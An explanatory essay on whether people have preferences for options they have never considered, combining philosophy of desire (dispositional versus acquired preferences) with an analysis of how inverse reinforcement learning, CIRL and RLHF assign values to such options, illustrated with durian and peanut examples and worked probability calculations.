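# Whether AI should infer a person's preferences for options that person has never considered

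## What it would mean to prefer something you have never considered

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to build systems that infer what people value from their behaviour, choices or feedback. These systems usually produce a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the person values it. But a person judges fairly few things in her lifetime, and an AI that shops, plans or designs products for her can bring about many more. The reward function has to give a number to the outcomes she has never judged too. Even giving them all zero ranks them against everything else.

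A classic result in decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) attributes to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that a large enough set of pairwise preferences fixes how strongly a minimally rational person prefers each thing. But the result takes those preferences as given, so if a woman has never compared durian with mango, someone must first decide which she prefers. One possible answer is that she prefers whichever she would like better if she tried both. People on every side of the dispute can agree that there are facts about what she would like, but they disagree about whether this counterfactual liking is a preference she has now.

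People fail to consider options for different reasons, and the reasons matter. Suppose a shopper buys a packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper packet of the same nuts two shelves down. (AI researchers have used a similar case to study how a machine can misread a purchase.) The cheaper packet is an unnoticed option, one of a familiar kind that she overlooked when choosing and would have seen if she had looked down.

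Durian, a spiny fruit from Southeast Asia with a smell that puts many people off, is an untried option for her. She has heard of it and could recognize it in a photograph, but she has never eaten it, and she can't learn how it tastes by looking at it.

An unconceived option is one the person has no concept of. Before anyone had thought of a motion-sensing game controller, the kind a player swings like a racket, nobody could wonder whether they would enjoy using one. "Unconsidered option" is the general term for unnoticed, untried and unconceived options. These categories overlap. For example, a cheaper packet of nuts in a spice the person has never had is partly unnoticed and partly untried.

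### Having a preference and being ready to acquire one

A person can have a preference about something that is not on her mind, since most preferences are out of mind most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months but spends nearly all of that time thinking about something else. His preference is occurrent while he is thinking about the skates. The rest of the time it is dispositional (the encyclopedia's word is "standing"), meaning that he still has it and it shows itself when the occasion comes. The same is true of dispositional statements in general. The encyclopedia's entry on belief points out that "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, but only if there are conditions under which she would run one.

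A dispositional preference always implies something about what the person would do or feel, which is why counterfactual likings look so much like preferences. But the fact that a person would come to like something doesn't imply that they already prefer it. Many healthy people who have never trained would run a six-minute mile after a year with a good coach, yet we don't say that they run six-minute miles.

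*Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (Robert Audi, *Noûs*, 1994) draws the distinction needed here, for belief. A dispositional belief is one a person already holds, while a disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief she does not yet hold. Byerly (2012), in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, uses two of Audi's terms to tell dispositions apart. Realization conditions trigger a disposition, and constitutive manifestations are what it then produces. For a fragile glass, these are pressure and shattering. One of Byerly's examples of a readiness to believe is the disposition to believe that one is seeing a black cat when one has the visual experience of a black cat. A person has this disposition even in a room with no cats, where she does not believe she is seeing one.

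Harry, an example from the encyclopedia's entry on belief, thinks plaid ties are hideous but is rarely aware of thinking so. Seeing someone walk in wearing one brings that existing belief to mind, whereas seeing the cat walk in gives him a new belief. The distinction applies fairly easily to desire. When Ben passes a shop window, he is reminded of a wish he already had. The shopper who eats her first durian and loves it seems to acquire a new preference, since the day before she had only a disposition to form one.

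An argument from Byerly suggests that the difference between having a preference and being disposed to form one is more than a choice of words. Byerly takes religious faith to be a disposition to form religious beliefs. Believers sometimes say that they believe because they have faith, and if faith simply were the belief, they would be saying that they believe because they believe. In the same way, "she loves durian because she was always the sort of person who would" sounds like an explanation, but it would explain nothing if being that sort of person already amounted to loving durian. The argument requires that the readiness explain a lasting state that was absent earlier, because dispositional preferences also explain things (Ben's wish for skates explains why he stops at the window). Her first durian does leave her in such a state. Afterwards she looks for the fruit at the market, recommends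 it to friends and misses it when it is out of season, none of which she did the week before.

One reply draws on a view that, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, some philosophers hold: only occurrent desires are real, and so-called standing desires are just dispositions to generate desires. If they are right, Ben's skates and the shopper's durian are cases of the same thing with different triggers, a shop window for him and a mouthful for her. The encyclopedia's answer is that standing desires help explain what people notice and feel. For example, Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen, and is delighted by it, because she has a standing desire to try new kinds of tea.

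We can use that answer as a test by asking what the supposed preference explains today. A love of durian that the shopper hasn't yet acquired explains nothing about her, since she now holds her breath when she walks past the durian stall. She may, like Nora, have a standing desire to try new things, and that might one day lead her to the stall. But wanting to try durian is different from preferring it, and plenty of people who want to try it would spit it out.

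It is more plausible that the shopper already prefers the cheaper peanuts, and work on belief again helps explain why. Most people believe that there are fewer than eleven planets, though hardly anyone has had the thought. On a common account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they believe it implicitly because they can swiftly derive it from their explicit belief that there are eight. Similarly, the shopper wants these nuts and would rather pay less for them, so she can instantly derive a preference for the cheaper packet. She can't derive a liking for durian that way from anything she now wants or knows. Swiftness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what she implicitly prefers and what she would merely come to prefer. Some stored attitudes are also harder to reach than others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes this of standing beliefs,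 and adds that different prompts bring them up differently.

### How theories of desire classify the durian

So far I have relied on the ordinary sense of "wanting". Theories of desire set stricter conditions, and they differ on whether the shopper already wants the durian, even assuming the shopper would love it.

On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) calls the idea that desires are motivational states the main dogma of the field. On the action theory, she has no desire for durian, since she is not disposed to do anything to get it even when it is cheap and in front of her. She would try to get it if she believed it was delicious, but she would then be acting on that new belief and her existing desire for delicious food, not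 on a desire for durian.

Other philosophers tie desire to feeling. On a simple version of their view, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so and displeasure in its seeming not to be so. Of the three theories, this one best supports the claim that she already prefers durian, because she is disposed to enjoy it. But she meets only half of the definition, since she has gone her whole life without durian and has never minded. The answer also depends on what counts as "seeming", because she is pleased when the fruit is in her mouth but dismayed when her host announces it for dessert and she thinks she is about to eat it.

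The pleasure of the first mouthful might still be evidence of a present preference. Some critics of the pleasure theory hold that pleasure ordinarily comes from satisfying a desire. One could then infer from her pleasure that the durian satisfied a desire. But that could have been a general desire for something sweet and creamy, and the pleasure alone doesn't show which desire it was.

According to the theory that to desire something is to believe it good, whether a shopper desires durian does not depend on how she would react to the taste. If she trusts friends who rave about it, she may well believe that eating it would be good, and then she desires it, even if the first bite would make her gag. If the smell convinces her that eating it would not be good, she does not desire it, even if she would love the taste. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie defend a variant on which the thing must *appear*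 good to the person, which is different from her believing that it is good. On this variant, if her friends convinced her that durian is good but the smell kept it from appearing good to her, she would not want it.

A more recent dispute among philosophers who draw on the science of reward bears closely on this question. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed that to desire something is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward upon receipt. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) revises their theory to require instead that the system expect or predict that the thing will be rewarding. The two theories seem to differ on whether someone who has never tried durian can desire it. Her reward system may well be set to treat the fruit as a reward when it arrives, even though it does not now predict that the fruit will be rewarding.

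The best support for the claim that people already have preferences about options they have never considered comes from theories that focus on the moment a person encounters the option. This support will not be very persuasive to anyone who thinks the purpose of desires is to guide people before that moment.

### In-between cases

Each of these theories treats one feature of desire as essential. Holistic theories require only that enough of the usual features be present, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has developed a version that suits unconsidered options. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) holds that to have an attitude is mainly to have dispositions that match, closely enough, those ordinary people would regard as characteristic of it. The dispositions concern outward behaviour, conscious experience and further thinking, and none of the three has priority.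 In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, Schwitzgebel (2024) gives the example of wanting his daughter to do well in school. He is disposed to encourage her, to feel good when she succeeds and disappointed when she fails, and to plan accordingly. He need not have a stored representation of the desire. Having a desire is like being an extravert, which is just a matter of being disposed to enjoy parties, make friends easily and so on.

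People match such profiles to different degrees, so for some people we can't correctly say either that they have the attitude or that they lack it. A dieter, for example, feels the urge to eat chocolate cake, and may even reach for it, while sincerely telling himself that he won't eat it. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, mentions a person who greatly enjoys ice cream on some occasions and detests it on others, though neither grief nor a full stomach explains the difference. On Schwitzgebel's view, the question of whether she *really* likes ice cream may have no answer beyond a description of the whole pattern of her reactions.

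In the case of the unnoticed peanuts, the shopper's dispositions closely match those of someone who prefers the cheaper packet. She would take it if she were shown it, and she would be annoyed at having overpaid if she were told a day later. The durian case is harder. She would enjoy eating the fruit, which is central to liking a food, but she lacks most of the other dispositions. She turns durian down when someone offers it, speaks badly of it and never plans a meal around it. This seems to be an in-between case, closer to not liking durian than to liking it. In the controller case, the person has almost none of the relevant dispositions, because someone without the concept of a thing cannot plan for it, hope for it or miss it.

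Schwitzgebel's remarks bear on how far his account supports the idea that a person can prefer something they have never considered. He allows that for a narrow preference, such as wanting a plum and not a peach, nearly all of the pattern that makes up the preference is counterfactual, and he does not rule out that in marginal cases an attitude might never show itself. But the attitudes he treats as central are ones that "actually show in our face and limbs and reasoning".

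Dispositions hold only when other things are equal, so a person can have an excuse for not showing one. Joe can believe there is beer in his fridge and still say nothing about it if speaking would set off a bomb. Ignorance is a weaker excuse. If Joe's fridge is full of Budweiser and he does not think Budweiser is a beer, it is vague whether he believes there is beer in it. Someone who thinks the shopper already likes durian has to treat her inexperience as something like the bomb, an obstacle hiding an otherwise complete pattern of dispositions. But removing that obstacle means giving her durian, and tasting it may change the dispositions it was supposed to reveal.

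The best way to describe an in-between case also depends on why someone is asking. A child who has learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is unsure who the Pilgrims were, believes it well enough for a quiz on dates but perhaps not for a conversation about European settlement. Schwitzgebel adds that her state of mind stays the same and only the best description of it changes. Similarly, a fruit importer estimating next year's demand could reasonably count the shopper among the people who like durian, but someone hosting her for dinner this evening should not.

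Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the account for belief and dispute its supposed advantage with in-between cases. Lauren Ashwell, in *Conflicts of Desire*, instead describes people who feel torn as having conflicting desires, which come with conflicting dispositions to act. On this view, the dieter has two whole desires rather than a half-desire. That is plausible for the dieter, who feels both desires, but it helps less with durian, because the shopper is repelled by the smell and feels no attraction to the fruit.

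### Whether the preference exists, and whether an AI should act on it

Even if everyone agreed on whether the shopper now has a preference for durian, it would still be open whether an AI should infer that preference and act on it. The first question is about her, while the second is about how others may treat her, and a person can consistently answer yes to either and no to the other. The two are easy to confuse because acting on a preference that someone already has looks like a service, while acting without one looks like steering.

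A person can have a preference without having given an AI permission to act on it. The shopper in the peanuts example does prefer the cheaper packet, but if she has told her shopping assistant to buy only what is on her list, it should do that. The dieter's urge for cake is also real, but software that orders him a cake because of it isn't helping him. Sometimes making the inference is itself wrong. A woman who has wanted to leave her job for a year without telling anyone can fairly object to her employer's software working this out from her emails, whatever it then does with the result.

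Conversely, suppose she has no preference at all about durian, only a readiness to form one. A friend may still offer her a spoonful, and an AI planning her dinner may still suggest a small portion, because she will probably enjoy it, can easily refuse it and loses very little if she hates it. Nobody preferred the motion-sensing controller before someone thought of it, and its inventors did nothing wrong in making one. The case for acts like these rests on the enjoyment they are likely to bring, how easily the person can say no, and perhaps her general taste for new things, none of which depends on her having wanted the thing all along. A designer who says she did want it all along is making a further claim about her mind, which needs separate evidence.

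## How inverse reinforcement learning, CIRL and RLHF treat unconsidered options

A value learning system has to assign durian a numerical value even if the shopper has no preference about it. That value depends on the system's evidence and on its designers' assumptions about the person who supplied it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's behavior as evidence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots, uses people's comparisons between outputs. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is more of a theoretical model, in which a person and a robot pursue a goal that only the person knows at the start.

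### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the person behaves optimally. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an explainer by Jordan Alexander, gives their test of whether a reward function fits someone who always takes the same action, number 1:

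(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

R lists the reward of each state of the world, and each matrix P lists the chances that an action leads from one state to another. I is the identity matrix, and γ discounts later rewards. The formula means that the person could never do better by switching to another action for one step and then going back. "Every other action" means every action in the AI's model of the situation, so an action she didn't know about counts as much as one she weighed.

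Many reward functions pass this test, and one that gives zero to everything always does, because then no action beats any other. So Ng and Russell added tie-breakers that favour small rewards overall and a wide gap between the person's action and the next best one. The preference for a wide gap works against options the person overlooked. If the next best action in the model is buying the cheaper peanuts, the AI will favour a reward function on which she would have been clearly worse off buying them.

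People make mistakes, and later methods allow for that. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assumed only that better actions are more likely, and they replaced the single best-fitting reward function with probabilities over many. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one rule of this kind covers a wide range of evidence, from demonstrations to someone switching a robot off in a panic. The rule, known as Boltzmann-rational choice, gives the chance that a person picks option c from a choice set C, the options she was choosing among:

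P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), summing over every c′ in C

The reward of c is r(c), and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she nearly always takes the best. The AI then updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it had given each reward function by the chance that someone with that reward function would have made this choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

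P(r | c, C) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

Every option in the choice set adds a term to the denominator of the first formula. If the AI includes X in the set and the person chooses something else, the AI lowers the probability of every reward function that assigns X a very high reward, because under such a function she would probably have chosen X.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a person chooses A over B, and the AI is weighing two hypotheses about her preferences. Under both, A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0. A third option, X, is worth 3 to her under hypothesis 1 and −1 under hypothesis 2. The AI initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, and β is 1.

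If the AI assumes that she considered X, her chance of choosing A is e/(e + 1 + e³), or about 0.114, on hypothesis 1 and e/(e + 1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.665, on hypothesis 2. After she chooses A once, the probability that she would love X falls from 50% to 0.114/(0.114 + 0.665), or 14.7%. After three such choices it is 0.5%. But if the AI knows that she did not consider X, the term for X drops out, and her chance of choosing A is e/(e + 1), or about 0.731, on either hypothesis. The probability that she would love X therefore stays at 50% however often she chooses A.

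The gap affects what the AI does next. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an AI can minimise its expected loss by acting on the average of the reward functions it thinks possible. At 50%, the average value of X is 1, the same as A, so X might well be worth suggesting. At 14.7%, the average is about −0.41, so X ranks below B, the option she has just turned down.

The mistake gets worse if the AI assumes that her choices are more reliable. With β = 2, a single choice lowers the probability that she would love X to about 2%. An AI that assumed she was perfectly rational would rule out hypothesis 1 immediately, because a perfectly rational person would not choose A over a better option.

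Treating options people pass over as rejected is often right, though. If she really had looked at X three times and left it, an AI that ignored this would still think there was an even chance she would love it, and would keep suggesting it. Much of what we learn from people's behaviour comes from what they could have done but didn't. Jeon and colleagues mention a neat row of shoes at the entrance to a house, which is evidence about the people who live there because somebody took the trouble to line them up. But nobody gives the AI a list of the alternatives. When someone demonstrates a task, these methods usually assume that she was choosing among every path she could have taken. Jeon and colleagues call such an unobserved set "risky" because the AI may get it wrong.

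### When the AI gets the choice set wrong

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheap, dull one that contains more. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The robot could then apply these supposed tastes to other purchases, such as her shampoo.

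They sorted the possible errors by whether the best option overall was among those the person considered (class A) or only among those the robot assumed (class B), and by whether the robot's set was too small, too large, or partly right and partly wrong. They left out cases where the person does something the robot had thought impossible, because the robot can then tell that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

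To compare the classes, they simulated a person and a robot in four 20-by-20 grid worlds, each with patches of lava and a goal in the bottom right corner. The true reward function combined a weight for lava, a cost for each step and a fixed weight of 2 for the goal. The simulated person picked the best path from her own choice set, and the robot tried to work out the unknown weights from that path. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by learning from the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Negative regret means the error helped.

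| Class | Did the person consider the best option? | The robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not make the robot behave worse. In B3, a few cases of very high regret, up to 24.7, raised the average.

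The small gain in A2 makes sense because the person has chosen the best option of all. The robot wrongly assumes she turned down some others, but she would have turned them down, so it still learns something true about them. Counting an overlooked option as rejected therefore does little harm if she would not have wanted it. But if she would have liked an unconsidered option best, the robot is in B2 or B3.

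Freedman and colleagues also built a fifth world around a mistake people might really make. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, as people may do because "goal" suggests an end point. The robot's choice set was not limited in this way, and included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person's best path to the goal was long and crossed some lava. The robot assumed she had turned down the lava-free path, so it learned a badly wrong reward function, with a regret of 0.666, and became less certain than it should have been.

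Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors cancel out, leaving zero expected regret, under two conditions. The person must choose the same option from her actual choice set as from the one the robot assumes, and the reverse mix-up, with the two sets swapped, must be equally likely. Each harmful mix-up is then offset by one that helps by the same amount. The result does not apply to an unconsidered favourite, because she would have chosen it if she had seen it, so her choice depends on which set she faces.

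In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of the person's true preferences. For example, a person might consider only two long paths through lava and take the one with slightly less lava. If every other path in the robot's set is shorter and has less lava, her choice is the worst in the set, and the robot infers that she wants to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible. This can happen only in B3, where the robot's set leaves out the even worse path that she rejected.

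For this reason Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards large choice sets. Their results support this advice, since the mean regret in B2 is about a ninth of that in B3. But the larger the set, the more options the AI treats as rejected when the person never thought of them. The experiments probably understate this problem, because they measure regret in the same world where the robot learned, and a mistake about one unused path may never matter there. An assistant that looks for new things someone would enjoy has to be right about the options that person never considered. The choice sets were also mostly random, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They propose that a robot could check its choice set with the person, which in the peanut case would take one short question.

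### Inferring what the person knew

An AI can also try to infer what a person knew and what they want at the same time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that does this for someone walking through a small town to find a meal. The diner values each restaurant to some degree and has beliefs about which ones are open. They may also be prone to temptation, and may or may not foresee it. The model infers which combinations of these features would explain the diner's route.

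In one episode the diner takes a roundabout route to the Vegetarian Cafe. They may have been avoiding the Donut Store, or heading for a Noodle Shop without knowing that it was closed. If the diner did not believe the Noodle Shop was open, its utility doesn't affect how well the model explains the walk, so the walk is no evidence about whether they like noodles. The worked example gives the same result when the AI knows that the person did not consider X.

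The AI can be uncertain about what she considered. Suppose that in the worked example it gives even odds that she considered X, and assumes she did so either every time she chose or never. The probability that she would love X then falls to about 38% after one choice of A and 36% after three. If the AI were certain that she had considered X, the probability after three choices would be 0.5%. The uncertain AI's figure stops falling because her repeated choices of A start to suggest that she doesn't know about X. After three, it puts the probability that she never considered X at 73%.

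Evans and colleagues compared their model with people's judgements. They asked 31 people to explain why a diner had gone to the more distant of two donut stores, and one wrote, "He did not know there was a closer location". The experimenters sorted the explanations into types. False beliefs and preferences scored higher than temptation, and the three highest-scoring types were the same for the model and the participants. In a further experiment, 50 people saw a diner choose the Donut Store twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. Of these, 54% judged that the diner preferred the cafe, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. This is modest evidence that the model's inferences from behaviour roughly match people's. But people can be wrong about each other too, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards to test such methods against.

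Modelling ignorance in this way suits unnoticed options best. The diner may not know whether the Noodle Shop is open, but he knows how good the noodles would be. The shopper knows she can buy durian, but not how much she would enjoy it. She sees the fruit on sale and turns it down, so an AI would be right to put it in her choice set. The AI would still misread her choice, because under the Boltzmann rule her chance of picking durian depends on how much she would enjoy it, when it actually depends on how much she expects to enjoy it. Ramachandran and Amir state the underlying assumption that the person is trying to maximise her reward and isn't exploring. Each time she walks past the stall, the AI becomes more confident that she would dislike the taste, though she is reacting only to the smell. Some researchers have started to model people who are still finding out what they like, as in *Learning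 the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026).

Correcting all these errors would still leave the AI without a value for durian. In the worked example, the AI that knows she did not consider X keeps its initial 50%, which its designers chose. Ramachandran and Amir discuss several starting assumptions that designers might make, including the Laplacian prior, which suits problems where most states have negligible rewards. They show that if the AI uses this prior and knows all of an optimal person's behaviour, the most probable reward function is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm picks. Most systems also describe options by their features, so a system that knows the shopper likes sweet, creamy foods may give durian a high score without any evidence about durian itself.

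Both hypotheses in the example also give X a value, either 3 or −1, and neither allows that she might have no preference about X yet. A designer could reasonably say that the number is only a forecast of how she would react, but then part of her supposed reward function describes what she would come to like, not what she wants now.

More data might not settle the matter. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay, considers whether an AI could learn everything humans care about from their behaviour if it had unlimited computing power and could observe people in any simulated situation, complete with false memories of their lives so far. Such an AI could watch how the shopper would behave if she had grown up eating durian. A commenter objects that someone with different experiences would be a different person with different values, so the simulation might reveal somebody else's tastes.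 The essay's author replies that the AI could keep her real memories and only add new experiences, which for durian means simulating a first spoonful, but grants that the values she ends up with may depend on which arguments she happens to hear.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the methods above, the AI watches someone who behaves as if it weren't there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a game in which the two work together. Their formal definition has these parts:

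M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ determines a complete reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which assigns a number to every combination of state, human action and robot action. P₀ gives the starting probabilities, and γ again discounts later rewards.

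The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ. Only the human sees θ, though both the human and the robot know how likely each value was. At every step they both see the current state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. Both therefore gain when the robot works out what the human wants, which gives the human a reason to help it.

This set-up assumes that the human knows what every possible outcome would be worth to her, including outcomes she has never met or imagined, because R covers every state and she knows θ. θ also stays the same throughout the game, so her present preference for an option always equals how much she would like it if she tried it. For example, if durian is worth 3 to her after the first mouthful, it was worth 3 the day before.

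Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show how a person can use her knowledge of her own preferences to teach a robot. The human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and the reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips. If she acts as though the robot weren't watching, she makes two paperclips, and the robot learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it began by treating all values as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to her, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one paperclip and one staple, which signals that she values both almost equally and leads the robot to make 50 of each.

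She can give that hint because she knows what large heaps of paperclips and staples would be worth to her, although she can make only two items herself. Assuming that knowledge is a fair simplification for paperclips, but the shopper doesn't know what durian would be worth to her. She could teach a robot only that she wants nothing to do with it. A robot that assumed she was well informed would treat her wrinkled nose as a deliberate lesson about the taste.

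CIRL's definition allows the human's behaviour to be any function of θ and of what has happened so far, so a designer could model someone whose actions ignore the part of θ that concerns durian. The robot would not then treat her refusals as evidence about whether she would like the taste. But the shared reward would still include a fixed value for durian from the first move. A designer can fairly easily model a person who doesn't know that value, but would have to change the definition of the game to model one who has no such value yet.

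Another defence is that θ might stand for general tastes the shopper knows she has, such as a liking for sweet or creamy food, and that the value of durian follows from them. This works well for the cheaper peanuts, but she can't derive a liking for durian from those tastes.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF removes much of the guesswork about choice sets by showing people the options. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. The system shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. She can pick one, mark them as equally good or say that she can't compare them. A neural network then learns a reward function that predicts her answers, using a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

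P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards the network gives the two clips. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and a choice set of two, but the AI no longer has to guess what the set was. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

In the worked example, asking the person directly would help a lot. If the AI shows her A and X side by side and she picks X, the probability that she would love X rises from 50% to 88%. If she picks A, it falls to 12%.

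This method also lets people judge things they could not have demonstrated or asked for. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about an hour of human feedback. Few of the raters had probably ever considered how such a robot should do a backflip, but they could tell which of two attempts looked better. The same approach could work for an unconceived option like the motion-sensing controller, once someone has built or at least described a prototype.

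RLHF shows raters the options, but a comparison reveals less about their preferences when they lack the experience needed to judge what they see. The shopper can judge the cheaper peanuts at a glance, but a chatbot that shows her a dinner plan with durian can't give her a taste. If she rates the plan low, she is judging a description of the meal, and the system still records a low score.

The procedure also makes little allowance for people who have not yet formed a preference. When a rater marks two clips as equally good, the system records an even split. When she says she can't compare them, which is the closest she can come to saying she has no preference yet, Christiano and colleagues leave her answer out of the data. The learned reward function still gives both clips a number, so it either ranks one above the other or scores them equally.

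OpenAI applied the method to language in InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the stages of its training. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons between pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to score answers. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on further prompts to produce answers that scored higher.

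About 40 contractors did the ranking. They wrote some of the prompts, but most came from OpenAI's customers, so the person who judges an unconsidered option is often not the person who will experience it. A contractor who loves durian may rank the dinner plan highly, even though the shopper who asked for the plan can't stand the smell. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that a contractor may misjudge what a user wanted. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

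Once trained on human judgments, the reward model in RLHF has to extrapolate to options nobody has judged. In the InstructGPT project, contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The final stage used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored every answer the language model gave to them. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward function covered the rest. In RLHF, then, people judge a small number of options, and the reward model can score any option the system produces. The score itself doesn't show whether a person ever judged anything similar.

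The InstructGPT team did guard against one danger of this. As a model searches for high scores, it may drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. So they subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's answers become unlike those it gave before this last stage. The penalty keeps the model closer to the kind of answer people have judged. But it penalises unfamiliar good ideas as much as unfamiliar bad ones. (Inverse reward design, a related method, instead treats a reward function that a designer wrote as evidence only about the situations the designer had in mind.)

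Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so the data don't determine where zero lies. The InstructGPT team set the zero point so that the contractors' own example answers scored zero on average. A score of zero therefore means that a new answer counts as roughly as good as a contractor's, not that the person has no preference.

Companies still use preference data but describe it only briefly in public. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), calls pairwise comparison one of the simplest and most common forms of human feedback in RLHF, and lists direct scores and longer rankings as alternatives. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) mentions data from users, human trainers and researchers, and says that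 OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. In September 2026, OpenAI attributed part of GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment to changes in "grading during reinforcement learning".

General descriptions of training on feedback could cover people comparing two answers, people scoring one answer at a time, or another AI doing the grading. The difference matters less than it might seem for unconsidered options, because in each case people or an AI judge a sample of outputs, and the trained model then produces others that no one has judged.

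The table compares how the three methods arrive at a value for an unconsidered option, with durian as the example.

| Method | How it treats an unconsidered option | What happens with durian | What would reduce the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Read as rejected, if the AI includes it in the choice set | Each refusal makes the AI surer that the shopper would dislike the taste | Modelling what she noticed and what she knew about it |
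| CIRL | Assumed known | She knows its value before tasting it, and the robot learns from her as it would from an expert | Modelling a human who knows only part of her own reward function |
| RLHF | Elicited from a rater, then extrapolated | A rater judges a description of it, and the reward model scores every other mention | Asking the person who will eat it, after a taste |

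## The view that the preference already exists and waits to be discovered

On this view, the value of durian to the shopper is already a fact about her, though neither she nor the AI knows it yet. Economists have developed this idea in the most detail. Standard economic theory assumes that people have a stable ranking of everything they could choose and know what it is. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott kept the stable ranking but questioned whether people know it. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people learn their own tastes through experience, and until then they may choose things that suit them badly.

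Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017) built a mathematical model of this view in *Preference Discovery*. They start with an example from one of the three, who had never eaten celeriac and expected it to taste bad, but liked it very much when she tried it. She had been missing out for years, and would have continued to if nothing had led her to try it.

In the model, a woman called Alice spends her money on some of N goods. The function u(x₁, …, xₙ | B) gives the utility she gets from amounts x₁ to xₙ, and B is a list of numbers that describes her tastes. Alice doesn't know B. At time t she believes that her tastes are Bᵗ, and she buys whatever would be best if that belief were right. Her loss at that time is

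Δuₜ = max u(x | B) − u(x* | B)

The first term is the most utility she could have got from the available goods with her money. The second is the utility she gets from x*, the bundle she actually buys. Both terms use B, because her true tastes determine how much she enjoys the bundle, whatever she believed when she bought it.

The model assumes that B never changes and that Alice's belief about a good changes only when she consumes it. If she wrongly believes that celeriac is bad, she never buys it, so she never finds out that she is wrong. If she wrongly believes that something is good, she will sooner or later buy it and find out that it isn't. Delaney and colleagues prove that Alice will eventually learn her taste for every good that she did not believe to be bad at the start. But her losses are certain to end only if everything she initially believed to be bad really is bad for her. Otherwise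 they can last a lifetime. Her choices still settle down, so to an outsider she seems to know what she likes.

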